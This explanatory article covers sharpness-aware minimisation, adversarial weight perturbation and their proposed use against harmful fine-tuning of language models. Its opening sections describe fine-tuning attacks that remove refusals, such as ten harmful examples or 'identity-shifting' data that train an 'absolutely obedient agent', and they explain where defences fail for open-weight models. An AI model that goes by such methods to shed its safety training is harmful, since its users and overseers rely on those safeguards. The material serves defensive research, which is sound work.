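# Worst-case weight-perturbation training and its use against fine-tuning attacks

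## How fine-tuning shifts a model's weights and can undo its safety training

Worst-case weight-perturbation training is a family of methods for training neural networks. Ordinary training searches for weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, at which the network makes few errors. These methods search for weights at which errors also stay low after a small change to the weights in the most damaging direction. Researchers introduced them in 2020 to make networks more accurate on new data and harder to fool with manipulated inputs. Since 2024, several groups have proposed using them to keep a language model refusing dangerous requests when someone trains it further. How much protection they can offer depends on how further training changes the weights.

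### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions that use adjustable numbers called weights. Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model and a standard test model in this field, has about seven billion weights. Written as one list, they form a vector w, a point in a space of about seven billion dimensions.

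Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(w). For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, averaged over the training text. The loss is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of one, about 0.7 at even odds and 4.6 at one chance in a hundred. The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little the opposite way:

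w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A training run repeats the step many times, each time computing the gradient on a small batch of examples. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Optimisers used in practice, such as AdamW, rescale the gradient for each weight before stepping, but the principle is the same.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Developers use it to turn a model that predicts internet text into an assistant. Part of this work is safety alignment, which means training the model to refuse harmful requests. Customers may then fine-tune the model again for their own tasks.

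The steps of a fine-tuning run add up to a single displacement of the weights. A run that starts at w and takes T steps with learning rate η and gradients g₁, …, g_T ends at w + ε, where ε = −η(g₁ + … + g_T). Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning in this form, as a search for the change in the weights that makes the target answers most probable. The displacement has a direction and a length ‖ε‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length can be large even when every entry is tiny. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 shift any one weight by about 0.00025 at most. Across seven billion weights, such shifts could still produce a displacement of length 20.

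Many fine-tuning runs use low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains only a small addition to them. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned matrix is W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so the run begins at the original model. The fine-tuned weights can still be written as w + ε, but ε can contain only changes of the form BA.

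### How refusals disappear

The fine-tuning loss measures error only on the new data and has no term for preserving refusals, which depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. Two other losses track what happens to safety during a run. The alignment loss f is measured on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and the harmful loss h on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments in which fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered h on both the training examples and unseen ones, while f rose with the share of harmful data. Safe answers became less probable, and harmful answers, which the model could already produce from what it learned in pre-training, became more probable.

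Qi and colleagues gave one of the first demonstrations. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model whose weights OpenAI kept private but which customers could fine-tune through an online interface. As a test they gathered 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share of answers with a grade of 5, before and after fine-tuning. (The starting values differ because the system prompts do.)

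| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. The identity-shifting examples contained no harmful text, but they trained the model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers with an affirmative phrase. The test prompts then addressed the model by that name, so that row reflects the effects of both the fine-tuning and the prompt, although the prompt alone had no effect on the original models. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary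 datasets of instructions and answers that people use to make models more helpful.

The benign results are less settled. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They also saw more damage at higher learning rates and with smaller batches. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) report in *Vaccine* that user data free of harmful examples did not efficiently break alignment on any of their three tasks. The survey by Huang and colleagues likewise shows hardly any effect from SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. However, the team chose that experiment's learning rate, 0.00001, partly because it kept harmfulness from rising much. Learning to output sentiment labels may also give a model little training in compliance, whereas Alpaca consists almost entirely of examples of compliance.

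Work on newer models supports Qi and colleagues' findings. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Harmfulness rose in every case, though how much depended heavily on the data. One group of datasets raised it nearly as much as openly harmful data did. This group included 100 Alpaca examples that the team picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, as well as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which few people would call benign.

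Most later experiments mix harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary dataset and report two numbers. The harmful score is the share of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier judges unsafe, so lower is safer. Task accuracy is the model's accuracy on the test set for the customer's task. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical series for Llama-2-7B-Chat after LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The harmful score was 2.4 with clean data, 17.6 with 10% harmful data and 46.8 with 20%. Task accuracy stayed between 81% and 84.3%, so checking it alone would not have revealed the loss of safety.

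Other experiments measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Researchers often compute it by searching each response for stock refusal phrases, which is quick but can misclassify responses. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the raw Llama-2 model sometimes repeated its system prompt, which their keyword detector counted as a refusal. Scores from different scoring methods and prompt lists are therefore hard to compare directly.

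### Who controls the run

In a fine-tuning service, the user uploads a dataset and the provider trains the model on it. The user may be malicious or may have failed to notice harmful examples in the data. In both cases, according to the threat model in the survey by Huang and colleagues, the user controls only the dataset. The provider chooses the algorithm, the learning rate and the number of steps, which gives it considerable control over how far the weights move. It can also filter the data, add safety examples and test the model before deployment.

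None of these measures was sufficient in the experiments of Qi and colleagues. OpenAI's moderation of training data, as it stood in 2023, flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all 100 but passed the identity-shifting examples. Mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Repeating the whole safety training after every customer's run would be expensive and could worsen the model's performance on the customer's task. That is the main argument for alignment-stage defences, which the provider applies once, before any customer fine-tunes the model.

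With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the attacker chooses the data, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights to train. An attacker who fails loses only computing time and can try again with different settings. The developer can act only before publication. The same is true of a published model from which the developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge by unlearning. A defence that works in the service setting, at one moderate learning rate, may give no protection here, and an experiment with fixed training settings cannot show whether it does.

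### Random shifts and worst-case shifts

Fine-tuning on ten examples can remove a model's refusals, but Peng and colleagues found that safety survives small random changes to the weights. They tested four open models, including Llama-2-7B-chat, by moving the weights in random directions, in proportion to the size of each layer, and measuring the attack success rate on 80 prompts from AdvBench, a common list of harmful requests. Around each model's original weights, they found a region where safety stayed at its original level, which they named the safety basin. At its edge, safety dropped almost in a single step. Scores on knowledge tests had no such plateau and declined gradually from the centre. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on this contrast to warn that capability usually fades gradually and recoverably under fine-tuning, while safety can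 be lost suddenly.

Fine-tuning the same Llama-2 model on ten harmful examples still raised its attack success rate from 0.2% to 85.2% on the full list of 520 prompts. Peng and colleagues plotted a run with 100 harmful examples epoch by epoch and found that the weights moved steadily towards the edge of the basin and then out of it, but stayed inside when 100 safe examples were added.

Both findings can hold if the basin is wide in nearly all directions and narrow in a few. At a minimum of some loss L, the gradient is zero, so a small shift ε in the weights raises the loss by about ½ εᵀHε. The Hessian matrix H records the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, the curvature is 100 along one direction and zero along all the others, and the shifts have length 0.1.

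- Along the sharp direction, the loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5.
- In a random direction, the squared length of 0.01 spreads evenly, on average, over 1,000 dimensions. The sharp one receives 0.00001, and the loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.00001 = 0.0005.

If a model has a thousand weights and its loss curves in only one direction, the worst shift raises the loss a thousand times as much as the average shift of the same length. In general, the average rise for a shift of length ρ in n dimensions is ρ²/(2n) times the sum of the curvatures. Springer and colleagues derive this formula for the loss of an alignment skill. In a model with billions of weights, a test with random shifts can therefore miss a very sharp direction.

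A random shift in the example would have to be about 32 times as long (the square root of 1,000) to do the same damage on average. Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of gap in ResNet-18, a trained image classifier, in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. They needed random weight shifts roughly 100 times as long as gradient-based ones to produce a similar loss.

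Fine-tuning follows gradients, so it doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Yang and colleagues compared two directions in Llama-2: the alignment direction, from the unaligned model's weights to the aligned model's, and the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far along the alignment direction, but safety fell quickly along the harmful one. They stress that the two directions are almost at right angles, but this explains little by itself, because in so many dimensions nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any given one, including the random ones that Peng and colleagues found harmless. Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning may start at right angles to the few directions to which safety is sensitive, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends its path into them. Their measure of overlap with those directions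 separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones after full fine-tuning, but showed no such clear pattern with LoRA.

### The min-max objective

Worst-case training puts the sharp directions into the objective itself:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within radius ρ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts w to reduce that worst-case loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the best-known method of this kind, approximates the inner search with a single gradient step.

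The milder alternative replaces the maximum with an average, minimising the expected value of L(w + ε) over random ε. Li and colleagues show that it can compete with the worst-case method for accuracy on new data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, plain random perturbation reached 76.77%, the worst-case method 77.15%, and an improved random variant 78.04%. To train models against an opponent who manipulates their inputs, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) uses the worst direction instead of the customary random one. According to *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), that work also showed that a low average loss around the weights is not enough for such robustness.

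For safety training, the alignment loss f can replace L. Suppose training reduces the inner maximum, the highest value of f within distance ρ of the weights w, to m. Then any fine-tuning run that ends within ρ of w leaves f at or below m, whatever data the user supplied, so the developer doesn't need to foresee the attack. This guarantee holds only if training found the worst perturbation, which no one can verify exactly for a large network. It also covers only the prompts in the developer's alignment dataset, and it doesn't apply beyond ρ, a limit that an attacker who has the weights can freely exceed.

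## Sharpness-aware minimisation and how it approximates the worst case

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues turned the min-max objective into a practical training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). They wanted image classifiers to make fewer errors on new images and did not address fine-tuning attacks. Several later safety methods reuse their shortcut for the inner maximisation and inherit its weaknesses.

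### What the generalisation bound justifies

A network generalises when it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. Let L_S be the loss on a training set of n examples, and L_D the expected loss on new examples from the same source. Foret and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the choice of training set,

L_D(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) + R(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where R is an increasing function. The loss on new data is at most the worst training loss in the neighbourhood plus a penalty for large weights. The worst training loss is itself the sum of the ordinary loss L_S(w) and the sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise within the radius. Because the exact form of R depends on details of the proof, the team replaced it with λ‖w‖², the standard penalty on large weights, and minimised the total.

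The bound motivates the method but does not show that it works. For a network with k weights trained on n examples, the penalty pushes the right-hand side above 1, the highest value the loss can take in the theorem, once ‖w‖² exceeds ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1). One of the team's main test networks has about 36 million weights and trains on 50,000 images. With ρ = 0.05, the bound gives no information about this network's loss once ‖w‖ exceeds about 0.004, and trained networks have far larger norms.

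The proof also works with the average loss under random perturbations, and replaces it with the maximum only at the end, because the maximum is at least as large. It therefore gives no reason to prefer the worst direction to a random one. The proof also concerns only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it implies nothing about a model that someone has fine-tuned on different data.

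### The one-step approximation

Finding the true worst perturbation of a large network is too expensive to do at every training step. For small ε, however, the loss is nearly linear:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + εᵀ∇L(w)

Only the last term depends on ε. A dot product of two vectors is largest when they point the same way, so the best choice within the radius is a step of length ρ straight up the gradient:

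ε = ρ ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

A full SAM update then has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(w) on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights temporarily to w + ε, with ε = ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + ε, on the same batch.
4. Return to w and descend with the new gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

Any standard optimiser can carry out the last step. Each update takes roughly twice the compute because it needs two gradient computations. The only new setting is the radius, for which Foret and colleagues tried six values from 0.01 to 0.5 and found 0.05 a solid default.

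Putting the chosen ε back into the linear expansion shows what SAM minimises:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖

To a first approximation, SAM penalises the length of the gradient as well as the loss. *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Adly and Le, 2026) shows that the loss can rise by at most ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + ½βρ² within the radius ρ, where β is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The second term limits the error of the approximation. The gradient term dominates on a slope, but it is zero at a minimum, however narrow, where only the curvature term remains.

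SAM makes one more approximation. The perturbation ε itself depends on w, so the exact gradient of L(w + ε) contains an extra term with the Hessian H, the matrix of curvatures. Writing ĝ for g/‖g‖, the chain rule gives this term as

(ρ/‖g‖) H (I − ĝĝᵀ) ∇L(w + ε)

The factor I − ĝĝᵀ removes any component along g. Since ∇L(w + ε) is approximately g + ρHĝ, the factor removes g completely and leaves an extra term of order ρ²/‖g‖, which vanishes to first order in ρ. SAM keeps ∇L(w + ε), which to first order in ρ is g + ρHĝ, the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖.

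The division by ‖g‖ suggests that omitting the extra term matters more late in training, when gradients are small. Foret and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a small network with and without the term. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near convergence. Training without the term gave lower test error, and they could not explain why.

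For example, the loss L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²) is ten times as sharp along w₁ as along w₂. At the point (0.1, 1), its gradient (10w₁, w₂) equals (1, 1). With ρ = 0.05, SAM perturbs the weights to about (0.135, 1.035), where the gradient is about (1.35, 1.04). Ordinary descent would reduce both weights by the same amount, whereas SAM's step is 35% larger in the sharp direction and only 4% larger in the flat one. The inner search is nearly exact here, since it raises the loss from 0.550 to 0.6276 and the maximum within the radius is 0.6285.

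Near the minimum, the search can fall far short of the worst case. At (0, 0.01) the gradient points only along w₂, so SAM moves to (0, 0.06), where the loss is 0.00175 higher. A step of the same length along w₁ would have raised the loss by 0.0125, about seven times as much. This case is extreme because w₁ is exactly zero, but a weak gradient is generally a poor guide to the sharpest direction.

### Results in image classification

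CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Foret and colleagues trained several networks on each, with SAM and with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Because SAM computes two gradients per step, they also ran SGD for twice as many epochs and reported the better of its two results. They chose ρ using a held-out tenth of the training images. The table gives the average test error over five runs. AutoAugment is a set of image distortions that enlarges the training data, and ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the network during training to prevent overfitting.

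| Network and training | CIFAR-10, SGD → SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD → SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, basic augmentation, 1,800 epochs | 3.5% → 2.4% | 19.1% → 16.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, AutoAugment, 1,800 epochs | 2.2% → 1.6% | 16.1% → 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, AutoAugment | 1.6% → 1.4% | 10.6% → 10.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.2 points, so chance does not explain the WideResNet gains. Careful tuning does not explain them either, since the AutoAugment results were the same with ρ left at 0.05. The gain was smallest for the network that already had the most protection against overfitting. On ImageNet, SAM lowered the best error of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%.

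SAM also made the minima flatter. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the largest curvature at the end of training was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM. In another test, 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images had random labels, and accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with SGD and 77.9% with SAM. SAM was running while the network learned from the bad labels, but an attacker who has a model's weights can train without it, so this result doesn't show that SAM would protect a model against harmful fine-tuning.

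The bound concerns a single perturbation for the whole training set, but the version that worked best split each batch across several processors and computed a separate weight perturbation on each, using only that processor's examples. Smaller groups of examples gave better generalisation, and sharpness measured on small groups also predicted generalisation better than sharpness on the full set.

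### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues objected to this notion of sharpness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Many networks use units that pass positive signals unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it can change the sharpness a great deal.

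Sharpness, measured as the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the weights, cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises. Suppose a network with one unit has input 1, output w₁w₂ and target 1, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. But a shift of length 0.05 can raise the loss to at most about 0.0026 from (1, 1), and to about 0.125 from (10, 0.1).

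Kwon and colleagues answered this objection in 2021 with adaptive SAM (ASAM), which measures perturbations relative to the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Revisited* (Yue, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes ASAM as replacing the limit ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ with ‖ε/w‖ ≤ ρ, where each entry of ε is divided by the corresponding weight. In the example, changing the weights by the fractions u₁ and u₂ turns the output into w₁w₂(1 + u₁)(1 + u₂). The same fractions then raise the loss equally from (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the objection no longer applies. The first-order solution becomes ε = ρw²g/‖wg‖, computed entry by entry, which moves large weights further than small ones. Adversarial weight perturbation uses a coarser relative radius, one for each layer.

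Ordinary SAM does distinguish between such equivalent networks. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, ran it on (xy − 1)², which is twice the loss in the example. Gradient descent stopped close to where it first reached the curve of minima, while SAM continued along the curve towards its flattest point, (1, 1). All points on the curve represent the same function, so the extra movement cannot have improved generalisation.

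The scaling of the weights could matter for a safety defence, because fine-tuning starts from the actual weights, and a short step does more damage from (10, 0.1) than from (1, 1). But an attacker who has the weights of a network with this symmetry can rescale them before fine-tuning. A radius of 0.05 around the published weights is then a poor measure of how far the attacker has to move the weights.

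### Taking more than one ascent step

A more thorough inner search would take several short steps uphill on the loss, recomputing the gradient after each one. Foret and colleagues trained WideResNets with one to five steps. For most of training, a single step found a perturbation that raised the loss nearly as much as several steps did, but near convergence the longer search found perturbations that raised it more. The extra steps hardly changed accuracy. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 2.77% with either one step or five, and on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 16.72% to 16.60%.

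Tiwary and Aananth (2024) argue in *1st-Order Magic* that better approximations of the worst case harm generalisation. Their results don't show this, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 97.3% and 97.4% whether training used one, two, three or five steps to search for the worst case. Networks trained with several steps were sharper, at 0.0081 to 0.0096 compared with 0.0048 for one step, each with a margin of about 0.003. However, the test measured sharpness with a one-step search, which favours the network trained against that same search.

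It is not obvious why this shortcut works. SAM computes a gradient at w + ε but applies it at w, and a step that lowers the loss at w + ε need not lower the maximum loss in the neighbourhood of w. Chen and Zhou (2026) argue in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the gradient at w + ε indicates the direction from w to the neighbourhood's maximum better than the gradient at w does, so stepping against it leads away from that maximum more directly. In the two-weight example above, the gradient turned from (1, 1) to (1.35, 1.04), towards the sharp axis. Chen and Zhou prove a version of this claim for losses that are approximately quadratic and curve upwards in every direction, provided that one looks far enough from w.

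The same account could also explain why extra steps may not help. After several steps along a curved path, the last gradient may have little to do with the slopes around w. Chen and Zhou illustrate this with a simulated two-dimensional surface, so the explanation is plausible but not established for large networks.

XSAM searches explicitly for the maximum loss near the current weights, w. It takes the direction from w to the last ascent point and the gradient at that point, measures the loss at a fixed distance from w in various directions between and around these two, and steps away from the point where the loss is highest. The direction of highest loss changes slowly during training, so XSAM needs to repeat the search only occasionally. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 hours with SAM. However, XSAM searches only one plane in a space with millions of dimensions.

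The quality of the inner search seems to matter little for image classification, but it matters more for a defence against fine-tuning, whose guarantee depends on finding the worst perturbation.

### Where a fixed radius prevents convergence

SAM evaluates the gradient away from the current weights, so it can keep moving even when they are at or near a minimum. One of Adly and Le's examples uses L = ½x², whose gradient is x, with a learning rate of 1 and ρ = 0.1. Starting from x = 2, SAM computes the gradient at 2.1 and steps to −0.1. It then computes the gradient at −0.2 and steps to 0.1, and it alternates between these two points forever, whereas ordinary gradient descent reaches zero in one step. On any quadratic with curvature β and a learning rate of 1/β, the magnitude of SAM's gradient at the current weights settles at exactly βρ.

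A smaller learning rate can fix this in simple cases. Si and Yun show that SAM without batch noise reaches the minimum of a smooth, strongly convex function (a bowl that curves upwards everywhere) if the learning rate is set suitably smaller for longer planned runs. For smooth non-convex functions, which are closer to neural networks, they prove only that the average squared gradient falls to about β²ρ². They also construct a wave-shaped function on which SAM settles at a distance proportional to ρ from a stationary point.

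Batch noise makes convergence worse. Even on a strongly convex function, SAM as used in practice can remain above the minimum loss by an amount of order ρ². On functions that are convex but not strongly convex, Si and Yun's construction can make the gap arbitrarily large. Their counterexamples are one-dimensional and designed to be difficult, so they show that SAM is not guaranteed to reach the minimum in general, but not how often large networks have this problem. The CIFAR results suggest that it does not prevent good accuracy.

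Adly and Le propose a clipped rule that shrinks the perturbation in proportion to the gradient once the gradient is small, which provably drives the gradient to zero. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, a clipped variant reduced the gradient to 10⁻⁸ after 174,433 gradient computations. With ordinary SAM, the gradient was still about 0.003 after 800,001 computations. The test problems had at most five variables, and the rule needs an estimate of β, which is rarely known for a large network.

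Exact convergence also has a drawback for robustness, because the radius within which the clipped method searches for higher loss shrinks to zero along with the gradient. Adly and Le do not claim that the method finds flatter minima. A safety defence needs low loss over a radius that remains above zero at the end of training, so it may do better to accept a small residual gradient.

### Reducing the cost of the second gradient

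SAM's two gradient computations cannot run in parallel, because the point at which the second gradient is taken depends on the result of the first. Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) remove this dependence in *SAMPa* by taking the perturbation from the gradient at a nearby auxiliary point, which a second processor can compute while the first computes the perturbed gradient. If communication between the processors takes no time, training runs up to twice as fast, though total computation stays the same. They also prove convergence for smooth convex losses with a fixed radius, given suitably small learning rates.

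The choice of auxiliary point affects how well the method works. Xie and colleagues first tried reusing the perturbed gradient from the previous update, which needs only one gradient per step, but this performed worse than plain SGD.

In *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Deng and Pang (2025) split SAM's gradient into the ordinary gradient and a second-order part, which corresponds to ρHĝ in the derivation above. They save computation by reusing the second-order part across updates. They report accuracy comparable to SAM's on CIFAR and a speedup of about 40%.

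### Whether flatness explains the gains

SAM improved accuracy in most of the original experiments, even against a baseline trained for twice as many epochs. Researchers still dispute whether flatter minima are the reason. As evidence that they are, Foret and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of 40 measures of network complexity by Jiang and colleagues, in which a sharpness-based measure correlated best with generalisation. The drop in curvature from 24 to 1.0 is also consistent with that explanation, but SAM could have changed both curvature and accuracy without one causing the other.

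Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn. In artificial classification tasks, they found that a tighter boundary between classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly, and they conclude that flatness is not a universal proxy for generalisation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) defends the opposing position. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of measure, since the rescaling example shows that the same network can be flat or sharp depending on how one measures distance.

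Tiwary and Aananth replaced SAM's gradient-based perturbation with a random one of the same length, which offers another test of the explanation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.9%, halfway between 96.5% for SGD and 97.3% for SAM, and CIFAR-100 results followed a similar pattern. They infer that much of SAM's benefit doesn't depend on the worst direction. However, they ran only the random version themselves and took the SGD and SAM figures from Foret and colleagues. A random shift of length 0.05 hardly affects the loss of such a large network, so differences between the two experimental set-ups may account for part of the gain. Foret and colleagues' comparison also favoured gradient-based perturbations over random ones.

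SAM does not always find the flatter of two minima. Yue and colleagues built a surface with a sharp minimum at a loss of 0.28 and a flat one at 0.36. SAM ended in the sharp one because its objective includes the ordinary loss as well as the sharpness. Their variant, WSAM, lets the user choose the weight on the sharpness term. It still ended in the sharp minimum when sharpness was weighted 1.5 times as heavily as the ordinary loss, but reached the flat one when the ratio was 19.

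A safety defence can work whichever side is right about generalisation. SAM's accuracy gains are not evidence that the defence will work, because Foret and colleagues measured them at the end of training rather than after further fine-tuning had changed the weights.

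## Adversarial weight perturbation in training against adversarial inputs

Wu, Xia and Wang posted *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* in April 2020, some months before SAM appeared. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains networks against worst-case changes to their weights. It updates the weights almost exactly as SAM does, but within training that already includes a worst-case search over the network's inputs.

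### Adversarial inputs and robust overfitting

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change each colour value in the image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack, repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, changes the image to increase the loss, and brings the total change back within the limit. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, so it depends on the attack's strength.

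Adversarial training runs an attack like this on every training batch and fits the network to the altered images. Its loss is

L_adv(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, δᵢ a change to the image within the limit, and ℓ the loss on one example.

Networks trained against adversarial inputs generalise poorly. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy reached 84% on the training images but only 43% on the test images. In ordinary training, the gap stays below 10 points. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at epoch 103, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*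 (2025), it is more severe when the attacker can make larger changes, and fairly mild at a limit of 2 out of 255.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the gap was linked to the sharpness of the loss around the weights. They moved the weights in random directions and measured the adversarial loss, attacking the images afresh at each point. Earlier studies had found no clear relation, but they had reused images attacked at the original weights, which understates the loss elsewhere. With fresh attacks, the loss around the weights was flat until epoch 103 and became sharper as the gap widened. Several known improvements to adversarial training also produced a flatter loss and smaller gaps. Stopping training early gave the flattest loss of all but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because the network had by then reached only about 60% on the training images.

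### One weight change for the whole batch

AWP adds a second maximisation, over the weights:

min over w of max over ε of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(w + ε; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Each image has its own worst change δᵢ, but all images share one weight perturbation ε because changing the weights affects the loss on every image. Sharing ε also saves computation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) explains that every example has its own worst weight perturbation, and that a single pass through the network cannot compute them all. SAM therefore also shares one perturbation across a batch.

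A weight perturbation shared across images raises the loss less than a separate perturbation for each image would. Suppose the loss on one image has the gradient (3, 1) with respect to two weights, and the loss on another has the gradient (−1, 1). Separate shifts of length 0.1 could raise the two losses by about 0.32 and 0.14. The average gradient is (1, 1), and a shared shift of length 0.1 in that direction raises the first loss by about 0.28 and leaves the second unchanged.

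With the default settings, one AWP update has four steps.

1. Perturb the inputs. Start each image at a random point within the limit and take ten PGD steps at the current weights w.
2. Perturb the weights. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and move the weights uphill by ε.
3. Descend. Compute the gradient again at w + ε, on the same altered images, and take an ordinary training step.
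4. Return to the centre by subtracting ε.

The last two steps combine into w ← (w + ε) − η∇L(w + ε) − ε, where L is the loss on the altered images. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper pointed out that ε cancels, which leaves w ← w − η∇L(w + ε), the same form as SAM's update.

The search is approximate because step 1 finds the worst images for w, not for w + ε. Alternating between the first two steps can correct this, but two or three rounds improved robust accuracy only slightly and added considerable computation. Taking five or ten gradient ascent steps on the weights instead of one made almost no difference.

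Wu and colleagues report that AWP adds about 8% to training time. Two reviewers doubted this, and one thought total training time could more than double. A rough count supports the lower figure. Ten PGD steps and one training step already need eleven gradient computations per batch, and AWP adds a twelfth, an increase of 9%. SAM also adds one gradient computation, but this doubles the computation because ordinary training needs only one per batch.

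### A radius for each layer

AWP limits the perturbation separately in each layer l:

‖ε_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖

A γ of 0.005 lets each layer's weights change by at most 0.5% of their norm. The limit is relative because the typical size of the weights differs from layer to layer, and because of the rescaling problem that also affects SAM.

For example, if two successive layers each have weights of length 10 and γ = 0.005, AWP can move each layer's weights by up to 0.05. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10, which can leave the output unchanged, changes the lengths to 100 and 1 and the limits to 0.5 and 0.005. Because the limits scale with the weights, AWP still searches the same set of altered networks. A fixed limit of 0.05 per layer would instead let the first layer change by only 0.05% and the second by 5%.

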